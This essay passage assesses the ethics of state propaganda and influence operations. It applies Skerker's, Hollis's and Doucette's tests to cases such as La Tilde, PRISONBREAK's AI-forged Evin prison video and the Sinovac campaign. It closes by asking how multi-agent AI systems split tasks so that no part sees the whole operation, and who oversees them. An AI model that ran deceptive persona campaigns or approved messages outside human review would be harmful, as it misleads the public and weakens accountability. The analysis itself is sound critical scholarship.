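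Some of the persuasion is open. Global Voices' *Ethiopia's urban renewal projects and turn toward aesthetic propaganda* (2026) describes glossy videos of rebuilt streets on the official accounts of the prime minister's office and the Addis Ababa city administration. Viewers know who published the videos and can discount them accordingly, but they may struggle to check them or find out what was left out. CPJ's *Under the shadow of fear* (2026) reported that, before the June 2026 election, the authorities had revoked Reuters' accreditation and journalists had received informal warnings. One editor said his team struggled even to learn which areas would vote.

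### Who may address everyone?

A government might answer that it is only taking part in public debate, as anyone may. Miller's account of who may do this starts with a member of a community speaking publicly to the rest of it. His examples include a prime minister's national address and Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, urging Americans on CNN to get vaccinated. In principle every citizen has a right to speak this way, but mass media can let everyone listen while only a few people speak. Miller says that choosing the speakers requires a fair procedure, and concedes that one may be hard to find.

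Foreigners have no such right, because they are not members of the community. In his defence of banning Russia Today, Miller adds that citizens jointly hold the right to listen, and so may jointly refuse to. He thinks a democracy must ban a foreign state's channels if that state is waging cognitive warfare against it. He agrees with the legal scholar David Sloss that large platforms should close Russian and Chinese state accounts. Private conversation between a Russian and an American is still protected, and general appeals to national security cannot override that protection.

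The weak step is the claim that citizens hold the right to listen jointly. One person can watch a foreign broadcast without anyone else's help, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives "everyone" the freedom to receive information regardless of frontiers. If the right belongs to each listener, a majority cannot give it up on behalf of a minority. Miller could still argue that propaganda damages elections, which citizens do share. But then a government would need evidence about the particular channel, and would need to show that a prominent label would not be enough.

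Bans are also easy to abuse. Warsaw Pact governments jammed the Voice of America and called it American propaganda. An elected government, too, may find it convenient to treat critical reporting as foreign subversion. Decisions about bans would be safer with a body that ministers do not control. Miller proposes an independent authority of this sort to set standards for social media content.

He would also have that authority verify the identity of every account holder, and would normally require people who post on politics to more than 100,000 followers to identify themselves publicly. These rules would make it harder to run an invented persona like Karim, but they would also endanger real people. Schroeder and colleagues cite Egyptian activists who kept personal details off their accounts to avoid reprisals, and suggest that users should be able to prove they are real while keeping a pseudonym.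 That would protect the activists and still exclude Karim, provided that the government that invented him could not also issue him identity documents.

### A chatbot with the ministry's name on it

Suppose a health ministry offers a chatbot that argues for measles vaccination and says at the start of every conversation who runs it and what it is for. The chatbot deceives nobody about its sponsor, and the ministry could defend it in parliament without making it less persuasive. The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion gives no reason to think secrecy would work better.

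Everyone who watched Fauci on television heard the same words, but the chatbot tells each parent something different in private. In this it resembles the individually targeted messages that Miller condemns, although the parents chose to open the chatbot. The ministry could restore most of the missing public scrutiny by publishing the chatbot's instructions and letting outside researchers read a sample of conversations with the names removed.

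Accuracy would be harder to ensure. Models in the largest experiments averaged about one inaccurate claim per conversation. At that rate, a million conversations would put about a million inaccurate claims under the ministry's name. Because the most persuasive models tend to be less accurate, the ministry should choose the one that informs parents best, even if another persuades more of them. It should also program the chatbot to mention the vaccine's known side effects without being asked. A parent who learned of them later from someone else would have good reason to distrust the ministry's next campaign.

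Parents must also be free to ignore the chatbot. It should not write to them uninvited, search their medical records or posts for fears it could use to persuade them, or tell officials which parents it failed to persuade. Clinics should not require parents to talk to it as a condition of treatment. In the European Union, the ban on manipulative AI would also apply, since a health campaign cannot use the exemption for defence. Doctors, journalists and opponents of the policy also need to be able to respond to what the chatbot says.

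Some subjects should be off limits however clearly the ministry labels the chatbot. Whether a vaccine prevents measles is a question of fact, and a health service has expertise on it that parents lack. Whether the law should compel parents to vaccinate their children is partly a question of values, so a government may explain its position but has no special authority over the answer. A government should not use any public money to persuade voters to keep it in office. Ministers can campaign for re-election, but they should do it as candidates, with the same tools as their opponents.

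## How do real operations fare under the proposed tests?

An officer who has to decide today whether to post as Karim has no time to settle what manipulation is. Several writers have therefore reduced the moral questions to a short test. Skerker designed one for junior service members, with four questions:

1. Does the message deceive people, or is it likely to stir up anti-social emotions such as hatred or fear?
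2. Are the people who receive it liable to be deceived or manipulated?
3. Does it serve a just purpose?
4. Is the harm from its secondary effects proportionate to that purpose?

Only deceptive or inflammatory messages have to pass the liability test. Skerker approves of the Voice of America's broadcasts, which would fail if the test also applied to honest messages, because their listeners had done nothing to lose their protection. Every message needs a just purpose and proportionate secondary effects. An operation that fails is "presumptively immoral", meaning that a liberal state has strong reasons to avoid it. Skerker leaves open whether a state could ever be justified in going ahead anyway.

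The Karim persona fails quickly. The army invented him, and a shopkeeper who pays insurgents out of fear has not forfeited his right not to be deceived, so the officer can end the assessment there.

The question about purpose can be harder to answer. In 1964 the Czechoslovak secret service sank chests of genuine Nazi documents in a lake where a television crew was about to film a search for Nazi gold. The crew found them, and the publicity led to more time for prosecuting Nazi war crimes. Many people would welcome that result, but Skerker judges the operation unjust because its purpose was to damage West Germany's reputation and weaken opposition to totalitarian states. No one could reach that verdict without knowing the motive, even if they knew everything else about the chests.

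### Factors, rules and risk levels

The legal scholar Duncan Hollis proposed five factors in 2018 for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable. As Cibralic reports them, they are:

- transparency, or whether the sponsor is open, unclear or posing as someone else
- deception, or whether the information is true
- purpose, which may be to shift general attitudes or to produce a particular act, such as a vote
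- scale
- effects, which are worse the more measurably people lose their free will

Hollis sets no threshold for acceptable influence, so his factors are better for comparing two operations than for approving one. Cibralic likes that none of them depends on whether the speaker is foreign, but criticizes Hollis for trying to separate influence that is a normal part of human life from influence that is controversial. Espionage and political advertisements that exploit people's biases are both normal and controversial. Cibralic also criticizes him for listing the factors as if they were alike. Deception is questionable even on a small scale and for a good purpose, but scale is not questionable in itself, since a health ministry does nothing suspect by giving true advice to millions of people.

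Doucette (2015), in *Blurred Lines*, proposed a code of ethics for the Canadian forces' "influence activities", which include psychological operations and public affairs. Doucette, a major, wrote it as a student at the Canadian Forces College, so it is not official policy. The paper argues that just war theory cannot govern this work, because the theory tells soldiers not to target non-combatants and influence activities usually address them. The code has three rules:

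1. Respect all non-combatants. Cause them no physical harm, make armed conflict less likely, tell the truth and keep promises.
2. Keep influence activities legitimate and credible. Be able to show what is happening and why, and minimise risk.
3. Avoid directing information attacks at domestic or supportive audiences.

Doucette defends honesty mainly on practical grounds, because people who catch an army lying stop relying on what it says. During the Oka crisis of 1990, a land dispute between Mohawk protesters and the authorities in Quebec, the Canadian military announced that it would not fire first. Doucette thinks the announcement helped end the crisis peacefully. It could calm people only as long as the soldiers kept their word.

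A flat rule against lying to civilians is much easier to apply than one that requires judging who is liable. It would rule out Karim, but also the false flood warning that gets people out of a village before a massacre. Doucette's rule about domestic audiences is looser because, as explained, it forbids only "aggressive" activities meant to win Canadians' support. The planners of Canada's pandemic campaign five years later could have argued that their campaign was not aggressive.

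Van Diggelen and colleagues rated the moral risks of fighting hostile influence campaigns with AI. They drew on two workshops with ten specialists in Adelaide in May 2024, and began from a real case. After a man stabbed shoppers in Sydney that April, accounts on X falsely named a student, Ben Cohen, as the attacker, and a television channel repeated the claim. The researchers listed what an attacker and a defender each do in such a campaign, then sorted the activities into three levels loosely inspired by the EU's AI Act:

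| Risk | Activity |
|---|---|
| Extreme | An attacker creates content that uses psychological techniques |
| High | A defender detects hostile accounts, removes posts, bans users, or deters the attacker with a campaign of its own |
| Medium | A defender slows the spread of posts, rewards good behaviour, educates users, gathers intelligence or regulates platforms |

The researchers present these ratings as first ideas for discussion. The ratings for removing posts and banning users reflect a real danger, since software may wrongly flag some minorities more often than others. The rating for deterrence is harder to defend. They lower the risk of a defender's psychological campaign from extreme to high because it is a counteroffensive, which they admit is controversial. They object to the attacker's campaign partly because it targets a whole population without distinguishing combatants from civilians,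 and civilians on the other side could make the same objection to the defender's campaign.

### News with an accent

La Tilde is a news site for Latin America, with articles in Spanish and English. A defence official quoted in *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026) described it as a messaging platform for US Special Operations Command South, which runs special forces missions in South and Central America and the Caribbean. Work on the site began early in 2026, and it still seemed unfinished when The Intercept published Biddle's investigation on 2 June.

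The site mixes advice on personal finance with praise for American military operations. One article calls the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, "The Perfect Operation" and cites information that La Tilde had obtained exclusively. The site claims to employ dozens of freelance reporters, but its articles have no bylines, and AI-detection software flagged several that Biddle tested. A promotional video shows a newspaper with a garbled headline, a common sign of AI generation.

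A small link at the bottom of the site opens a page that describes La Tilde as the product of an international media organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". The page does not mention the military. When Biddle asked the special operations command about its role, a spokesman sent back the text of that page and declined to comment further. US Southern Command, which coordinates American forces in the region, denied any association with the site.

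Nobody has shown that La Tilde changed anyone's opinion, but the exposure of its half-hidden sponsor gave a hostile broadcaster a true story. Villar (2026), in *Pentágono promueve web y contenido con IA para impulsar intervenciones*, reported it for the Venezuelan broadcaster teleSUR two days after The Intercept. The Canary, a British news site, covered the story under the words "fake news", although Biddle's main complaints were about the sponsor, the slant and the use of AI.

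### A plan to automate influence

The parent command of the same special operations forces has wider ambitions. Its technology wish list, quoted in Biddle (2025), *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"*, includes a system of AI agents with "specialized roles to increase the scale of influence operations". The command writes that the information environment moves too fast for military personnel, and it hopes that software could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

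This is a plan, so nobody can judge its audience, messages or effects. But its stated aim of suppressing arguments already raises a moral question, because suppressing an argument means stopping people from hearing it or taking it seriously rather than answering it. An agent that drowned out a village's critics with true statements would have the effect McKenna fears from a flood of one-sided arguments.

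### A call to go to a bombed prison

On 23 June 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. Iranian authorities said the attack killed 80 people. Human Rights Watch places the strikes between 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05 an account on X posted an AI-generated video that seemed to show the blast at the prison entrance, and several international news outlets republished it as real. From 12:36 other accounts urged the people of Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, saying the area was safe.

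*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, traced these posts to PRISONBREAK, its name for a network of more than 50 accounts. The operators created the accounts in 2023 but published almost everything after January 2025. The accounts posed as ordinary Iranians and called for a revolt. During the war they told people to withdraw their money and posted what seem to be AI-generated scenes of unrest outside banks. They also forged a BBC Persian report that officials were fleeing the country.

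Fittarelli and colleagues could not prove who was responsible. They think an Israeli agency, or a contractor working closely with one, is most likely. They consider an American operation possible but less consistent with the evidence, and an operation by any other government unlikely. Their best evidence is the timing, since someone posted the video while the bombs were still falling. The accounts' activity also matched office hours in Israel's time zone. A skilled team might have made the video without advance notice of the bombing, but they find this less plausible.

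No crowd came to the prison. Most of the calls to go there attracted almost no response, although one drew 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. In Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025), a note on a podcast interview, Fittarelli says the campaign "never had any traction in real life".

In August 2025 the network shared a fake video in which three well-known Iranian singers performed a protest song with new lyrics calling for revolution. All three live in Iran and have been in prison for supporting earlier protests. One of them, Toomaj Salehi, had been sentenced to death by one court before another overturned the sentence. The video had only 466 views when the researchers checked, but one suspicious official would have been enough to endanger the singers. The singers, like Ben Cohen in Sydney, were not the audience. Skerker and Hollis both concentrate on the people a message addresses, so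 an officer using either test could easily overlook the people the message impersonates.

### Other people's newspapers

Russia's operation in Argentina depended on access to real newspapers and websites. Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists, obtained documents from a network called "the Company", which came under the control of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Agents claim in the documents to have placed about 250 articles in more than 20 Argentine outlets between June and October 2024, on a budget of around $280,000, or about $1,120 an article. The agents had reason to exaggerate their success to whoever was paying them, and they seem to have handled part of the money in cash, which makes it hard to trace.

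This operation did not require AI. Writing 250 articles is cheap, and much of the money presumably went on getting them published. AI is more useful to a sponsor that owns the outlet. For example, the operators of DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site, used an OpenAI model to rewrite other people's articles. In both cases, readers mistook a foreign government's material for ordinary journalism.

China's material can reach Latin Americans in a similar way. *Media Vassalage*, a study by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, describes the broadcaster teleSUR as a front for "information laundering" by Russia and China. Information laundering means passing on a government's material while hiding its source from readers. The researchers collected 705 articles by searching for subjects such as Taiwan, and later added 659 from an archive of teleSUR's site. They then used software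 to look for matching text elsewhere online.

A match shows that two texts share an origin, but not that a Chinese official asked teleSUR to publish anything, since news organisations often reprint agency reports. An article that openly credits a Chinese state agency is ordinary foreign news. The same words under a teleSUR byline would mislead readers about who wrote them, even if teleSUR had copied them on its own initiative.

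Cibralic cites research on a different kind of operation, China's domestic "50c army", whose commentators pose as ordinary citizens while posting on the government's behalf. They mainly change the subject or bury criticism under cheerful messages. A truth-checker might find nothing false in any of these posts, but readers would still misjudge what their fellow citizens were talking about.

### The campaign against Sinovac

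The U.S. military's campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines, which Reuters exposed in 2024, began before generative AI could write convincing posts in bulk. The military used fake accounts that posed as Filipinos. Their readers were civilians deciding whether to get vaccinated against a deadly disease, and for many of them Sinovac's vaccine was the first available.

### The results side by side

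In the table below, the first four rows apply Skerker's questions and the other five apply Hollis's factors.

| | La Tilde | Plan for AI agents | PRISONBREAK | Russian articles in Argentina | Chinese material on teleSUR | Sinovac campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or inflammatory? | Yes, for readers who miss the notice | Depends on use | Yes | Yes, about who was behind the articles | Yes, if teleSUR hid the origin | Yes |
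| Audience liable? | No | Not specified | No | No | No | No |
| Just purpose? | Disputed | Not specified | Disputed | Doubtful | Unclear | No, it undermined public health |
| Effects proportionate? | Unknown | Too early to judge | Almost certainly not | Unknown | Unknown | Very unlikely |
| Transparency | Grey | Not specified | Black | Grey or black | White or grey | Black |
| Deception | Mostly slanted praise | Not specified | Forged video and news | Depends on the article | Depends on the article | Misleading health claims |
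| Purpose | General attitudes | Control of narratives | Revolt | Unclear | Probably general attitudes | Refusal of a vaccine |
| Scale | Unknown | Large by design | More than 50 accounts | About 250 articles claimed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Effects | None known | None yet | Fooled news outlets, raised no crowd | None known | None known | Never measured |

The Sinovac campaign does badly on both tests, and no plausible missing fact would change that. Even if the posts persuaded nobody, officers tried to frighten civilians away from a vaccine during an epidemic to embarrass a rival. The campaign also breaks Doucette's rules on truth and physical harm.

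PRISONBREAK is almost as clear a case, although its supporters could offer a better defence. Iran's government censors the press and tortures prisoners, so helping people to overthrow it might be a just purpose. Skerker was inclined to excuse the CIA's counterfeit East German magazines, but those carried accurate information, whereas the Evin video was a forgery. He also worried about what might happen to the magazines' readers. That worry is far more serious when the message tells unarmed people to walk to a prison that was bombed less than an hour earlier.

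### Where the tests disagree

The two tests treat failed operations differently. Under Hollis's effects factor, PRISONBREAK looks fairly mild, because hardly anyone followed its call to gather outside the prison. Skerker's test requires an officer to forecast the harm before the operation starts, so the low turnout does not excuse the people who ran it. Skerker's test is better for deciding whether to approve an operation, while Hollis's is more useful afterwards, when investigators want to know how much damage the operation did and perhaps who should receive compensation.

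Skerker and Hollis also mean different things by purpose. Skerker asks whether the goal is just, while Hollis distinguishes campaigns that seek a particular act from those that shift attitudes. Under Hollis's distinction, a ministry that urges parents to vaccinate their children has a more worrying purpose than a campaign that slowly teaches people to despise a minority. Hollis recognises that his factor leaves open which purposes should count against an operation, and it is of little use until someone answers that. The distinction does capture one real difference, because the immediate danger is easier to foresee when an operation asks for a particular act, as it was for the operators of PRISONBREAK, who knew exactly where they were sending people.

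The plan for AI agents exposes a gap in Skerker's test. The plan's purpose is to increase scale, but none of his four questions is about scale. An officer could consider scale under secondary effects, but only if he reviewed the campaign as a whole. If he applied the four questions to one post at a time, ten thousand posts would look no worse than one. Cibralic is right that scale is not wrong in itself, but it multiplies any wrong the campaign does.

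The tests again give different results when a hidden sponsor spreads a true message. Hollis scores transparency and truth separately, so accurate articles placed secretly in Argentina would do badly on transparency and well on truth. Skerker treats false attribution as deception and therefore asks whether the readers are liable. They are not, so the articles are presumptively immoral even if they are accurate. Doucette reaches the same conclusion more directly, because he holds that forces should present their activities to the public for what they are. Skerker's and Doucette's approach protects the shopkeeper better, since the schoolteacher really was murdered and only Karim was invented.

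### How visible must a sponsor be?

Whether La Tilde is an open or a deceptive operation depends on what counts as telling readers who is speaking. Its notice truthfully discloses that the US government pays for it, so an officer filling in a form could write "true attribution". Biddle makes a similar point, calling the notice a token disclosure that lets the government say it technically informed its readers.

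A notice that readers never see cannot help them judge a source, so disclosure should be judged by what ordinary readers understand. If a hundred people from the intended audience read an article and most cannot identify the US government as its publisher, the operation is deceptive for practical purposes, even if the article links to a page that discloses this. An army could run this check in an afternoon before publishing.

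The notice should also identify the right part of the government. Many Latin Americans would read an article from a publicly funded broadcaster differently from one by the special forces, particularly when the article praises a special forces raid. The phrase "international media organisation" suggests the broadcaster. Someone who sees only a screenshot or a paid advertisement won't see a notice at the bottom of the site, so the sponsor's name has to be in the image or the post itself.

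Some earlier operations did better. US Special Operations Command's early news sites, for example, named their military sponsor. Congress still nominally ended the programme's funding in 2014, after a debate about whether such influence mattered, according to Lawfare. A commander might conclude that openness goes unrewarded, but the less open sites that followed have not escaped notice either. X users marked at least one post from a later Pentagon-linked network as misleading and added the missing context.

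La Tilde differs in an important way from a case that might seem to support it, Cibralic's hypothetical American officials who secretly give Latin American media true information about China. Those officials report on someone else's conduct, which a journalist could check independently. In La Tilde's article on Maduro's capture, the American military praises its own operation, and the reader's best reason to doubt the article is who wrote it.

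### Facts that only the operator has

Outsiders can establish a surprising amount about an operation. Fittarelli and colleagues, for example, used public timestamps to work out what hours PRISONBREAK's staff kept. But some of the facts a verdict depends on are in the operator's files.

The assurance that the area around Evin was safe is the clearest example. The strikes had apparently ended 18 minutes before the calls to go there began. If the people behind the accounts knew that no more bombs were coming, the statement was partly true, though it ignored armed guards and damaged buildings. If they did not know, they were risking the lives of anyone who believed them. Somebody in the chain of command knew which was the case, but research on X cannot settle it.

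An operation's purpose is just as hard for outsiders to establish. The Argentine documents record payments and articles, which are weak evidence of what Russian intelligence hoped to achieve. La Tilde's managers may want to explain American policy, prepare the public for another raid, or simply spend a budget. The answer to Skerker's question about purpose depends on which of these they want, but the published articles would look the same in each case.

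An outsider can still give a conditional verdict, as with the safety claim. When officials withhold facts that would endanger nobody, critics may also fairly assume that those facts would not help the government's case. A government may have good reason to hide an informant's name, but it has no comparable reason to hide which command runs a public news site or how many people read it.

Officers can make an operation easier to judge later by writing down their answers before it starts. A dated record would show what harm they expected, what evidence they had that the audience was liable, and who had checked. Without one, people tend to remember having foreseen whatever happened, and investigators have no forecast to compare with the actual effects.

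### Could a junior officer apply them?

A lieutenant can usually tell whether a message is deceptive, since she knows, for example, that Karim does not exist. She can also recognise an obviously innocent audience, such as patients at a clinic, and an obviously unjust purpose, such as driving an ethnic group from its homes.

She will struggle with the rest. Whether a particular shopkeeper is liable depends on evidence she may never see and on a theory that philosophers dispute. Skerker does not expect her to verify the purpose herself. He holds that security professionals may act on lawful orders that appear to serve national security, even if the orders turn out not to, unless the purpose is patently unjust. This is reasonable, because an army could not function if every lieutenant reconsidered the country's foreign policy. But it also means that when she answers "yes" to the question about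 purpose, she is often only repeating what her superiors told her. Skerker wants analysts to forecast the secondary effects, because one person with a checklist cannot.

The test is therefore more useful for stopping operations than for approving them. A junior officer who answers honestly can identify Karim as a case she must not decide alone, and Skerker would send any deceptive or inflammatory message to senior officers. But a commander who treats her four ticks as permission passes responsibility down to the person who knows least.

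### Could an AI agent?

If the AI agent that writes the messages also approved them, it could answer the same questions in a second, but it would have the lieutenant's difficulties and some of its own. It takes the purpose from its instructions, so its answer about justice would mostly repeat what its operators had written. It would judge liability from posts and purchases, and most of the people on the list in the earlier example were not liable. It would also have no information about whether another strike on the prison is due unless somebody supplied it.

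The design that special operations forces want could make this worse. In a system of specialised agents, one might choose the audience, another write the text and a third decide when to post. The writing agent's inputs may not show that the readers are frightened civilians, and the scheduling agent's may not show that the text is false. Each task could look acceptable on its own while the operation as a whole failed the test. Some person or system has to assess all the parts together, and a person has to be responsible for that assessment.

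It would be safer to let an agent stop messages but not approve them, because stopping a harmless message by mistake would usually cause only a delay, while approving a harmful one could get somebody killed. The agent might hold back any claim that a place is safe until an officer confirmed it, or refuse to imitate a living person such as Salehi.

PRISONBREAK, the fastest operation described here, suggests that there is time for human review, contrary to the usual objection. Within an hour of the last strike, the network had posted a second, professionally edited video urging people to go to the prison. Fittarelli and colleagues take this as further evidence that its operators knew about the attack in advance and had prepared for it. If they had time to edit the video, they could also have had someone consider what would happen to the people who obeyed it.

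### Who answers for the result?

Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that when a machine makes the decisions, it becomes unclear who is accountable for mistakes such as silencing a whistleblower. They want humans to keep control over decisions that affect human values, and they want the community to accept the people in control. A defending government can try to meet this condition through elections or by involving users in decisions about how the AI behaves. An army that addresses foreigners can hardly meet it. The shopkeeper, for example, did not choose the officers who run Karim and cannot dismiss them.

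That makes it more important for someone on the army's side to answer for what the system does. The natural choice is the officer who approved its purpose, audience and limits, because those decisions determined what the agents would try. If he chose to run a system whose messages nobody would review, he should not escape blame because he never saw the one that did the harm. The engineers share responsibility if they hid a known fault, as does a minister who demanded results that honest messages could not achieve.

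A spokesman for US Special Operations Command told Biddle that the Pentagon's rules ensure accountability by "requiring human oversight and decision-making" in its use of AI. That phrase could describe an officer who reads every message or one who only switches the system on. When a reporter asked who was behind La Tilde, a much simpler operation than the one the command hopes to buy, one headquarters sent him the text of a web page and another said it had nothing to do with the site.
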